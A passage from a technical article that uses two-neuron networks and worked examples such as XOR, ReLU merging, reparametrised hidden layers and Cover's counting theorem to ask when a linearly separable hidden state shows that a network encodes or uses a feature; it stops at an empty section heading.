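# Linear Separability in Two-Neuron Networks as Evidence That a Feature Is Encoded

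## What it means for a hidden state to encode a variable

Two sets of points in a plane are linearly separable if some straight line has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. In three dimensions the line becomes a plane, and in more than three a hyperplane. The idea is useful in studying artificial neural networks because a network's internal activity for any one input is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Researchers who want to know whether a network encodes a fact about its input (that a sentence is true, say, or that a picture shows a dog) often look for a line or hyperplane that separates the points for which the fact holds from those for which it does not. When they find one, they tend to write that the network represents the fact, or represents it explicitly.

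A line that separates a network's hidden states by the value of a feature may not show that the network encodes that feature. Networks with only two hidden neurons are useful for studying this question because all their hidden activity can be plotted in two dimensions.

### A network with two hidden neurons

The simplest network of this kind passes its numerical inputs to a hidden layer, a layer of neurons between the input and the output. Each hidden neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The resulting list of activations is the network's hidden state for that input. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden state, and the weights in that sum are the readout.

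Suppose there are two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two hidden neurons with no bias:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(2x2 − x1)

In this invented example, the output is y = 2h1 − h2 − 2, and a positive y counts as "yes". There are four possible inputs.

| x1 | x2 | Sums before ReLU | Hidden state (h1, h2) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
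| 0 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 |

With h1 on the horizontal axis and h2 on the vertical, the hidden states form a scatter plot of four points. The network should answer "yes" exactly when x1 is on, regardless of x2. A larger set of inputs gives more points, and these often fall into clusters. A cluster is a group of hidden states that lie close together because the network treats their inputs alike. In an extreme case, if we add a third input, x3, and both hidden neurons give it a weight of zero, the eight possible inputs still produce only four points, each a cluster of two identical hidden states.

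A line in this plane is the set of hidden states h for which w·h + b = 0, where w is a pair of weights, b is a constant and w·h stands for w1h1 + w2h2. A yes/no variable is linearly separable if some choice of w and b makes w·h + b positive for every "yes" state and negative for every "no" state. For x1, w = (2, −1) and b = −2 work, giving 2 and 3 for the two states with x1 on and −2 for both states with x1 off. Dividing these values by the length of w, √5, gives signed distances from the line, and the nearest states are about 0.89 away. No other separating line is farther from its nearest states, so 0.89 is the margin. The variable x2 is also separable, with w = (1, 2), b = −3.5 and a smaller margin of about 0.67.

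No line separates the "yes" and "no" states of a third variable, "exactly one input is on" (exclusive or, XOR). The "yes" states are (2, 0) and (1, 2), and the "no" states are (0, 0) and (3, 1). The segment joining the "yes" states crosses the segment joining the "no" states. If a line separated the two pairs, each segment would lie entirely on its own side of the line, so the crossing point would have to be on both sides at once.

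To find w and b for a real network, researchers freeze the trained network, collect hidden states for many inputs whose true labels they know, and fit w and b by a standard statistical method. The fitted classifier, called a linear probe, is not part of the network, even when its weights match some of the network's own. The separating weights for x1 above are also the readout weights, but those for x2 match no weights that act on the hidden state. The size of a probe's weights can also mislead. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) gives a two-dimensional example from brain imaging in which one of two measured channels contains no information about the stimulus. A linear classifier still gives that channel a large negative weight, because the two channels share noise and subtracting the uninformative one reduces the noise in the other.

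### Why two neurons

Two hidden neurons are too few for almost any practical purpose, but their activations can be fully shown on a two-dimensional plot. The essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) describes how one can watch such a network train: each axis shows the activation of one neuron, the hidden layers move the data points around, and the output layer divides the plane with a line.

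The plot of two neurons also shows the whole space, whereas a plot of a larger network shows only one view of it. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) shows several three-dimensional views of a single seven-dimensional representation. In one view, two of the five surfaces look impossible to separate from the rest, but in others a flat plane separates them cleanly. With two neurons there is no other view to try, so if no line in the plot separates the classes, they are not linearly separable.

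We can also inspect the connections in the example above, which consist of six weights and one bias. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, recommend trained network models to neuroscientists because researchers can observe all of a model's activity and connections, which they can't do with a brain. The task's designer also knows which variables generated the inputs, whereas nobody has such a list for a language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained their small networks on synthetic data because real features come with no ground truth.

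If no line separates the values of a variable in a two-neuron plot, the layer may just have too few neurons, and a wider network might arrange the values differently. Suppose the points of one class form a disc and the points of another form a ring around it. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* proves that a network with the smooth activation function tanh cannot separate the two classes if no layer has more than two neurons, however many layers there are. If a layer's weight matrix has an inverse, the layer stretches and bends the plane without cutting or folding it, so the ring still surrounds the disc. If the matrix has no inverse, the layer flattens the plane onto a line or a point, and some of the ring lands on top of the disc. Adding a third neuron makes the problem trivial.

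### What "explicit" has meant

The idea that information is explicit when a hyperplane can separate it comes largely from neuroscience. DiCarlo and Cox consider every retinal image that one face could produce as it turns, moves and changes size. In a space with one axis per retinal neuron, these images form a curved surface. A second face forms another surface, and the two are tangled like sheets of paper crumpled together. The surfaces never touch, so the retina does carry information about which face is present, but that information is implicit because no hyperplane separates them. On this view, the visual system's job is to transform the representation in stages until a hyperplane can separate the two faces.

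DiCarlo and Cox cite evidence that linear classifiers could tell an object's category from the firing of about 200 neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, late in the visual pathway, despite changes in the object's position and size. More powerful nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population of neurons from V1, an early visual area. Because the classifiers were the same, the success came from the format of the late representation. Kriegeskorte and Douglas report that researchers discussing such results call information "explicit" in a neural code if a downstream neuron can read it out directly.

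Philosophy of mind has an older and broader account. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, ties explicitness to what a system must do to get at the information. The numeral "5" and the phrase "fifth root of 3125" pick out the same number, but the phrase is less explicit because a reader has to calculate to get the number from it. Explicitness on this account comes in degrees and is relative to a user, since someone who knows the powers of five by heart hardly has to calculate. Kirsh also gave a strict version, on which information is explicit only if the system can extract it in constant time. That version is hard to accept because it seems to exclude nearly every English sentence, since a reader must parse a sentence to understand it. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes up Kirsh's contrast between a "structural" and a "process" view of explicitness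 and defends a position between them, on which explicitness is a continuous dimension.

The linear criterion is a special case of Kirsh's scheme in which the user is one neuron in the next layer and can compute only one weighted sum and a threshold. By that standard, x1 and x2 are explicit in the four-point network. "Exactly one input is on" is not, but one more hidden layer could make it explicit.

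In research on artificial networks, the corresponding idea is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property of the input that a network might register. In Elhage and colleagues' formulation, each feature i has a direction W_i, and when several features are present with strengths x_1, x_2 and so on, the activation vector is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … . A familiar example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

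This requires more than separability does. In the table, the sums before ReLU follow the formula exactly: switching x1 on always adds (2, −1), and switching x2 on always adds (1, 2). After ReLU, switching x1 on adds (2, 0) if x2 is off but (2, −1) if x2 is on. A line still separates the states with x1 on from those with x1 off, but x1 no longer corresponds to a single vector. A feature can also have a fixed direction without being linearly separable, because other features with overlapping directions can push some states to the wrong side of any line.

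Authors differ on how general they mean the linear representation hypothesis to be. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 16 papers that had used the term by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. They distinguish a strong form, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. Known counterexamples are evidence against the strong form, but the weak form is close to unfalsifiable because its defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the linear features. They recommend limiting each claim to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one distribution of inputs. Claims about two-neuron networks meet this sensible requirement almost automatically.

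### The case for the linear criterion

The argument for focusing on lines is that a single neuron in the next layer can detect any variable that a line separates. Such a neuron takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, adds a bias and applies ReLU. If w and b separate a variable, a neuron with those weights and that bias is active for every "yes" and silent for every "no". In the example, ReLU(2h1 − h2 − 2) gives 2 or 3 when x1 is on and 0 when it is off. A yes/no variable over a finite set of inputs is linearly separable exactly when a single neuron can detect it in this way.

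DiCarlo and Cox make the same point about biological neurons, since one neuron can implement a linear decision in one step. Elhage and colleagues argue that linear representations are the natural format for a neural network because linear functions make up the vast majority of its computation. Several layers together can build and decode nonlinear representations, but their intuition is that this is probably inefficient.

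All this establishes that the next layer could read the variable. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that calling linearly decodable information "usable" assumes that the brain can decode linearly and not otherwise. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) rejects that assumption. Individual neurons already compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, populations of them can compute with features that no linear decoder recovers, and which codes a brain uses is a question for experiment. The same is true of an artificial network with enough further layers. *Decoding the Brain* calls the inference from "we can decode it" to "the brain represents it" the "decoder's dictum". It traces the dictum partly to the belief that whatever a linear classifier can exploit must be used, or usable, by the brain, but these are different claims, because information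 can be usable without ever being used.

### Decodable, separable, used

Three claims are therefore in play whenever someone points to a dividing line, and researchers do not always say which they mean.

In the weakest sense, a hidden state encodes a variable if the variable is decodable, meaning that some probe of any kind can predict it from the hidden state. In the four-point network, x1, x2 and "exactly one input is on" are all decodable, because the four hidden states are distinct and a lookup table can serve as the probe. The ignored input x3 is not decodable, because each hidden state occurs equally often with x3 on and off.

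A probe can beat chance even when the variable is not linearly separable. No line sorts all four points by "exactly one input is on", but a line that cuts off one corner sorts three of them correctly, so a linear probe could score 75% where guessing scores 50%. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that in brain data one often cannot tell whether a decoder's errors come from noisy measurement or from the representation itself. In an artificial network the activations are exact, so errors come from the representation or from a badly fitted probe. They also warn that a classifier with many weights can fit the particular cats and dogs in its training set, so only a test on different cats and dogs supports a claim about the categories. This applies equally to artificial networks. A separating line can also exist by accident, especially when there are few points.

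The claim that the variable is used concerns the other side of the hidden layer, the path from hidden state to output. A variable is used if changing its encoded value in the hidden state changes the output in the way its role in the task predicts. Here x2 is instructive. It is decodable and separable, yet the network's answer never depends on it. Apart from the one state that ReLU altered, x2 moves the hidden state along (1, 2), and that direction is perpendicular to the readout (2, −1), so the movement cancels out of y. Ostojic and Fusi call such directions output-null. (The altered state is why y is 3 in the last row of the table and 2 in the second, a difference that leaves the answer at "yes".)

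Larger systems also show a gap between what can be decoded and what is used. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collect examples from brains and machines in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. Language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require, and a probe's accuracy in recovering a property is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Lee and colleagues also distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and hold that a probe provides evidence only about formation.

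Researchers test whether a network uses a variable by overwriting the hidden state partway through a run, letting the rest of the computation proceed, and comparing the new output with the old. In the example, the input with both x1 and x2 off has hidden state (0, 0) and output y = −2. Replacing that state with (2, 0), the state for x1 alone, changes y to 2, as expected if the network uses x1. Replacing it with (1, 2), the state for x2 alone, leaves y at −2. Researchers can also add a direction vector to the state. Adding (2, −1) to (1, 2) gives (3, 1), the state the network produces when x1 and x2 are both on. Adding the same vector to (0, 0) gives (2, −1), which no input can produce because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Researchers may learn little about how the network normally works from the output of an impossible state.

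## XOR with two hidden neurons

XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. In the input plane, the "yes" points are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the "no" points are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so each class occupies one diagonal of a square. No line can separate the two classes because the diagonals cross, which is also why no line separated them in the earlier plot of four hidden states.

A network that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs therefore can't solve XOR. One hidden layer with two neurons is enough if its weights rearrange the four points so that a line can divide them. The weights of the four-point network in the previous section did not do this, but more than one other set of weights does.

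### Two exact solutions

Network A counts the inputs that are on and then corrects for the case where both are:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2h2

Network B has one neuron for each way in which the inputs can differ:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2

An output above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| x1 | x2 | Hidden state in A | Output of A | Hidden state in B | Output of B |
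|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Both networks classify every input correctly, and each maps the four inputs to three clusters that do not lie on one line. A merges the two "yes" inputs, while B merges the two "no" inputs. A line can divide three such clusters in any way, so a variable is separable in either network exactly when it has the same value for both inputs that the network merges.

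| Variable | Input plane | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | not separable | separable, by h1 − 2h2 = 0.5 | separable, by h1 + h2 = 0.5 |
| OR | separable | separable, by h1 = 0.5 | not separable |
| AND | separable | separable, by h2 = 0.5 | not separable |
| x1 | separable | not separable | not separable |
| x1 and not x2 | separable | not separable | separable, by h1 = 0.5 |

Textbooks often describe XOR as "OR but not AND". This description fits network A, because h1 is positive when OR is true, h2 is positive when AND is true, and the readout gives them opposite signs. Replacing the hidden state (2, 1) with (1, 0) switches AND off while leaving OR on, and the output changes from 0 to 1, as the description implies. The description fails for network B, because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same hidden state, so no probe of any kind could recover OR from it. We therefore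 can't infer from a network's success at XOR that it computes OR as an intermediate step.

The row for x1 shows that neither hidden layer preserves it, even though flipping x1 always flips the correct answer. The best possible probe for x1 classifies both unmerged inputs and one of the merged pair correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. Each hidden layer combines x1 with x2, and the readout needs only the combination.

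Two inputs allow sixteen yes/no variables, including the two constant ones. Lines in the input plane separate fourteen of them, all except XOR and its negation. Lines in either hidden plane separate only eight. Two neurons can never make all sixteen separable, because any four distinct points in a plane can be split into two groups that no line separates. Merging points reduces the number of separable variables further.

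A ReLU layer divides the input space into regions according to which neurons are active, and inside each region it acts as a single linear map plus a constant. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) distinguishes two ways the layer can map different inputs to the same hidden state. Inputs from the same region can merge because the map there flattens the region into fewer dimensions, which Beshkov calls the rank source. Inputs from different regions can merge because the images of those regions overlap, which is the overlap source.

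Beshkov constructs an XOR solution of each kind. The rank solution is network B with its neurons swapped and a bias of −0.5 on each, so that (0, 0) and (1, 1) leave both neurons silent and go to the origin. The overlap solution needs more machinery. Its first hidden layer has four neurons,

ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 0.5), ReLU(x1 + 2x2 − 0.5), ReLU(2.5 − 2x1 − x2), ReLU(2.5 − x1 − 2x2),

and its second hidden layer has two, which compute ReLU of the first activation minus the second and ReLU of the third minus the fourth. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) activate different neurons in the first layer, but both go to the origin in the second. The final arrangement of three clusters is the same as in B.

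Beshkov also proves that overlaps can't occur in a network with a single layer, because the hidden state determines which neurons are active and so which region the input came from. The hidden layers of A and B therefore both merge inputs through rank. A's hidden layer merges the two "yes" inputs, and its readout maps the two "no" inputs, which have hidden states (0, 0) and (2, 1), to 0. B's hidden layer merges the two "no" inputs, and its readout maps the two "yes" inputs, which have different hidden states, to 1.

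### Why the answer is always separable in the last hidden layer

XOR is the only variable in the table that is separable in both networks, and it must be separable because it is the output they compute. Suppose a network computes its output from its last hidden state as y = v·h + c and answers "yes" when y is above some threshold t. If the network is right on every input, then v·h + c is above t for every "yes" state and at or below t for every "no" state. The readout weights v therefore define a separating line, with the threshold raised slightly if a "no" state sits exactly on it. This holds for any number of hidden neurons, any activation function and any training method.

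So if a researcher already knows that a network solves its task, finding that the answer is linearly separable in the last hidden layer adds no information. The same problem arises when the network makes mistakes. If it is right on 90% of a set of inputs, its readout classifies 90% of their hidden states correctly, so the best linear probe on those inputs must score at least 90%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, prove a version of this for networks in training. They first show that the highest accuracy any linear classifier can reach is the fraction of the points in the largest linearly separable subset. They then show that when a network with one hidden layer is updated, its accuracy rises if and only if the hidden states become more separable, assuming the new readout is the best possible one for the new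 hidden states.

Zhang and colleagues also measured separability in layers further from the output, where the argument does not guarantee it. In networks of several designs trained to tell photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of cars, separability and accuracy rose together, and the layers nearer the output were more separable. However, when they pretrained a deep belief network layer by layer without using the labels, its hidden layers became less separable by class than the raw images. Ordinary training with labels then quickly raised the separability. They suggest that pretraining had still found useful features, which is plausible because training without labels does not directly favour features that separate the classes.

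Linear separability is guaranteed only for the network's own answer, and only in the layer that feeds a linear readout. It isn't guaranteed for variables the network was never trained to output, such as the XORs that researchers have found with probes in language models. Nor is it guaranteed in earlier layers, where the answer may be separable in a way that has little to do with how the network computes it.

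Beshkov's overlap solution is a good example. Here are the states of its first hidden layer, with the sum of the four activations.

| Input | First hidden layer | Sum | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5) | 5 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5) | 4 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5) | 4 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0) | 5 | (0, 0) |

XOR is already linearly separable in the first hidden layer, where the four activations sum to 4 for "yes" and 5 for "no", so a probe would score 100%. But the second layer depends only on two differences, the first activation minus the second and the third minus the fourth, and adding the same amount to all four activations changes neither. If we add 0.25 to each activation for the input (1, 0), the sum goes from 4 to 5 and the probe's output changes from "yes" to "no", while the second hidden layer stays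 at (1, 0) and the network still outputs "yes". The probe's score therefore doesn't show that the first layer computes XOR and the second layer passes it on.

No other probe could find a separating direction that the second layer uses, because no weighted combination of the two differences separates XOR. Both differences are 0 for the "no" inputs, while for the "yes" inputs they are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the "no" point lies halfway between the "yes" points. The second layer computes XOR by applying ReLU to these differences, and before that step the separable version of XOR does not contribute to the answer.

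### What training finds

Networks A and B were constructed rather than trained, and gradient descent, the usual training method, may not find either of them. In one informal experiment, a network with two hidden neurons and sigmoid activations (which squash any number into the range from 0 to 1) stayed at 75% accuracy on XOR even after the experimenters tuned its training settings. They then trained it 100 times from different starting weights. Most of the solutions they examined fell into groups with similar weights, and the largest group appeared to have 75% accuracy. In that group, both hidden neurons and the output neuron approximated NOR, which is true only when both inputs are off. Together, these gates compute OR, which agrees with XOR on three of the four input pairs.

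If the gates were exact, that network's hidden layer would have only two clusters, one for (0, 0) and one for the other three inputs. No readout could separate (1, 1) from (1, 0) and (0, 1), because all three would share a hidden state. The fault was in the hidden layer, so a probe for XOR would have reached at most 75% accuracy, like the network.

A few runs did reach 100%, and in all of them one hidden neuron was close to NAND (true unless both inputs are on) and the other was close to NOR. The hidden states were therefore near (1, 1) for no inputs on, (1, 0) for one and (0, 0) for two. As in network A, the two "yes" inputs share a cluster, and OR and AND are both separable. When the experimenters added a third hidden neuron, the network reached 100% on the first attempt. They could then delete one hidden neuron without changing any of the network's outputs, so the extra neuron had helped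 training find a solution that needs only two.

ReLU networks also get stuck. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) slightly alters the XOR data to exploit the ways training fails on the original. Under plain gradient descent, networks with four hidden ReLU neurons, twice as many as XOR needs, classified all the altered data correctly in only two thirds of runs. The paper reports that networks trained with Adam, a more aggressive method, tended to get stuck more often.

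When training succeeds, it does not always find the same solution. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) report that gradient descent from random starting weights yields six distinct two-neuron ReLU networks that solve XOR. The six form two families, which agree on the four inputs but compute different functions over the rest of the input plane. Networks A and B also differ in this way. At the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

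To compare the hidden layers, Theiss and colleagues use the representational similarity matrix, a table of the inner products between the hidden states for every pair of inputs. The inner product of two states is the sum of the products of their matching activations. Matrices from opposite families are nearly uncorrelated. For A and B, the correlation over all sixteen entries is about −0.02. The two hidden layers are therefore almost unrelated by this standard measure, even though a researcher could not tell the networks apart by testing them on the four inputs.

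The activation function also affects what information survives in the hidden layer. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two classes of two clusters each. They placed the cluster centres at random, which made the classes easy to separate in the input space. After training, they fitted linear classifiers to the trained label and to the other ways of dividing the four clusters into pairs.

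The trained label was easy to decode with either activation function, as it has to be. The untrained pairings were also highly decodable with both, but during training they became more decodable in ReLU networks and less decodable in tanh networks. A researcher who found an untrained variable in a ReLU layer might think that training had put it there for a purpose, even though training a tanh network on the same task would have made that variable less decodable.

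Alleman and colleagues attribute the difference to the slope of the activation function. In gradient descent, each input changes a neuron's incoming weights in proportion to the slope at that input. The slope of ReLU is 1 if the input activates the neuron and 0 if it does not, so a neuron learns only from inputs that already activate it, and different neurons specialise in different clusters. The slope of tanh is close to zero when the neuron's output is strongly positive or strongly negative. A strong response to one cluster therefore stops growing while the response to the other cluster in the class grows to a similar strength, and the neurons end up tuned to the difference between the classes. To test this explanation, they capped ReLU at 1, so that it flattened at both ends as tanh does. The capped networks behaved almost identically to tanh networks.

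This contrast does not apply directly to XOR. Alleman and colleagues moved the cluster centres step by step until each class lay on one diagonal of a square, which is the XOR arrangement. There, the hidden layers of both kinds of network reflected the labels only weakly. One of their measures was the parallelism score, the cosine of the angle between the shifts in the hidden state that a variable causes under different settings of the other variables. A score of 1 means that switching the variable on always moves the hidden state in the same direction.

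For XOR in network A, this score is about −0.71, because going from "no" to "yes" moves the state by (1, 0) when x1 is off and by (−1, −1) when x1 is on. In network B, the movements are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the score is 0. XOR is perfectly separable in both networks but has no consistent direction in either. The lack of a consistent direction matters when a probe is fitted to only some of the inputs. A probe fitted to A with x1 always off would classify states with a large h1 as "yes", so it would misclassify (2, 1), the state when both inputs are on.

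The difference between tanh and ReLU networks returned when the clusters were even slightly away from the XOR arrangement. Beyond a small threshold, tanh networks largely discarded the structure of the inputs and kept that of the labels, while ReLU networks kept strong traces of the input structure at every setting. Alleman and colleagues found the same tendency in convolutional networks trained on photographs, though the size of the effect varied.

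### The same function with a different hidden geometry

Networks A and B compute different functions away from the four corners, but even networks that compute exactly the same function can have dissimilar hidden layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, where the hidden state is h = W1x and the output is y = W2h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ changes the hidden state to Qh but leaves the output the same, because W2Q⁻¹QW1x = W2W1x.

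Let the hidden state be (x1, x2) and the readout (1, 1), so that the network computes x1 + x2. Now insert

Q = [5, 5; 1, −1], with inverse Q⁻¹ = [0.1, 0.5; 0.1, −0.5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The new hidden state is (5x1 + 5x2, x1 − x2) and the new readout is (0.2, 0). If we use [1, 1; 5, −5] instead, the hidden state is (x1 + x2, 5x1 − 5x2) and the readout is (1, 0).

| Input | Original state | With [5, 5; 1, −1] | With [1, 1; 5, −5] | Output of all three |
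|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (5, −1) | (1, −5) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |

With [5, 5; 1, −1], the states for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 2 apart and more than 5 away from the other states, so the plot resembles network A's. With [1, 1; 5, −5], the states for (0, 0) and (1, 1) are 2 apart and more than 5 away from the others, so the plot resembles network B's. Someone who inferred the network's purpose from these clusters would reach different conclusions for the two matrices, even though the network computes the same function with both.

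Multiplying the hidden states by an invertible matrix Q can change the distances between them, but it preserves linear separability. If weights w separate a variable before the change, wQ⁻¹ separate it afterwards, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. The same fourteen variables are separable in all three columns of states, and XOR is separable in none of them. Zhang and colleagues state that linear maps in general leave separability unchanged, but this is guaranteed only for invertible maps. A matrix of zeros, for example, sends every hidden state to the origin, so no line can separate them. Even an invertible matrix can change the margin. The matrix [5, 5; 1, −1] increases the margin for x1 from 0.5 to about 0.98.

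An invertible change also moves the separating line, so a probe fitted before the change may fail after it. Braun and colleagues simulated this by letting a network's weights drift randomly among solutions with the same output. A linear decoder that was optimal for the first hidden layer soon performed badly.

Many hidden geometries give the same output, yet trained networks often have hidden layers that mirror the structure of their task. Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that would favour such solutions by comparing two kinds of random noise. Noise in the inputs passes through both layers, so the error it adds depends only on the product W2W1. Inserting Q doesn't change that product, so robustness to input noise can't favour one Q over another.

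Noise in the weights changes the output more when the activations are large, because errors in the readout weights multiply the hidden state, and when the readout weights are large, because errors in the hidden layer's weights pass through the readout. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled noise, the added error depends on the sum of the squared activations over all the training inputs plus the sum of the squared readout weights. This quantity changes with Q, unlike the product W2W1.

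Both quantities are easy to calculate for the network that computes x1 + x2. The last row shows the solution that parameter noise damages least, with its weights rounded.

| Hidden state | Readout | Input noise: squared weights of W2W1 | Parameter noise: squared activations plus squared readout weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, x2) | (1, 1) | 2 | 6 |
| (5x1 + 5x2, x1 − x2) | (0.2, 0) | 2 | 152 |
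| (x1 + x2, 5x1 − 5x2) | (1, 0) | 2 | 57 |
| (0.64x1 + 0.64x2, 0) | (1.57, 0) | 2 | 4.9 |

The most robust solution drops x1 − x2. That difference never affected the output, but it made the activations larger, which increased the effect of errors in the readout weights. The solution keeps only the sum that the task requires, with its scale balanced between the hidden layer and the readout. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) now have the same hidden state, so x1, which was separable in the other three rows, can no longer be recovered.

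Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data alone determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix also depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights the network has. In their linear networks, the solutions most robust to parameter noise are all task-specific. These solutions can differ by a rotation or reflection of the hidden space, but the distances between hidden states are the same in each. Some of the solutions most robust to input noise are task-agnostic, and task-agnostic solutions can perform just as well on new data as task-specific ones. A hidden layer that mirrors the task is therefore better evidence of some pressure towards small activations and weights than of good generalisation.

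The theorems are about linear networks, and ReLU removes much of the freedom they describe. We can't insert an arbitrary Q into network A or B, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and mixing the neurons first would change the result. We can still multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its readout weight by the same number. Larger networks can also be changed in other ways. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until the hidden states of 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels for the training images stayed the same throughout.

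They also tested changes that preserve a ReLU network's function exactly, such as rescaling neurons, duplicating them, and adding neurons with no outgoing weights. When noise was added to the parameters, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplication did less harm than the other changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. The linear result therefore appears to hold in at least this nonlinear case, though this has been shown only by experiment and not proved.

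Adding a neuron can change which variables are linearly separable, as well as distances. If network B is given a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1), with a readout weight of zero, its output stays the same for every possible input, including those between the four corners. But the hidden states are now (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These points do not lie in one plane, so each of the sixteen yes/no variables can be separated by a plane (counting a constant variable as separable when all the points are on one side). OR, AND and x1 have therefore become linearly separable, even though the output does not depend on the new neuron.

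Theiss and colleagues call this operation feature addition, and prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes to a nonlinear network's weights changes the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating and scaling features. They split the similarity matrix into an essential part, which comes from the features the function needs, and an auxiliary part, which comes from the rest. In one of their XOR examples, they took a network from one family, added a neuron with zero readout weight, duplicated that neuron and rescaled both copies. The auxiliary part of the new matrix was almost perfectly correlated with the matrix of a network from the opposite family, and it moved the whole matrix closer to that network's geometry without changing the function. They also give conditions under which choosing the solution with the smallest norm removes the ambiguity and weights each feature by its contribution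 to the function. In the enlarged network B, the incoming weight of h3 increases the norm but contributes nothing to the output, so minimising the norm would set that weight to zero, and x1 would again be unrecoverable.

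## Untrained networks and separation by chance

The extra neuron in network B made x1 linearly separable although the output did not depend on it. A dividing line can also appear without training. If there are only a few clusters, a line may separate them by coincidence. Random weights also often preserve enough of the inputs' structure for a variable to stay separable. The more likely a dividing line was to exist anyway, the weaker the evidence it provides that the feature is encoded.

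### Counting separable labellings

Take N points in a plane and label each one "yes" or "no". There are 2^N ways to do this, and a line can separate only some of them. The usual count goes by the name of Cover's theorem, after a 1965 paper by the engineer Thomas Cover. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already proved the result a year earlier, and credited a version of the proof to Schläfli. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three of them lie on one line. For N such points in d dimensions, the number of linearly separable labellings is

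2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero if k is larger than n.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by induction that is easy to picture in the plane. Suppose we know the count for N points and add one more. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of all the points, because we can give the new point the label of whichever side it falls on. A labelling extends in two ways exactly when some separating line passes through the new point, because shifting that line slightly can put the point on either side. To count these labellings, we can rotate a line about the new point through half a turn. The line crosses each of the N old points once, so it divides them in N different ways, and each division gives two labellings. The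 new point therefore adds 2N to the count. One point has 2 separable labellings, so two points have 4, three have 8, four have 14, and N points have N² − N + 2.

| Points in the plane | Possible labellings | Separable labellings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 8 | 256 | 58 | 22.7% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 242 | 0.37% |

Fewer labellings are separable if the points are not in general position, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the exact number is then harder to find. For example, if three points lie on one line, no line can separate the middle point from the other two, so only 6 of the 8 labellings are separable. Merged points also reduce the number, which is why the two XOR networks made only 8 of 16 labellings separable.

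### Four clusters

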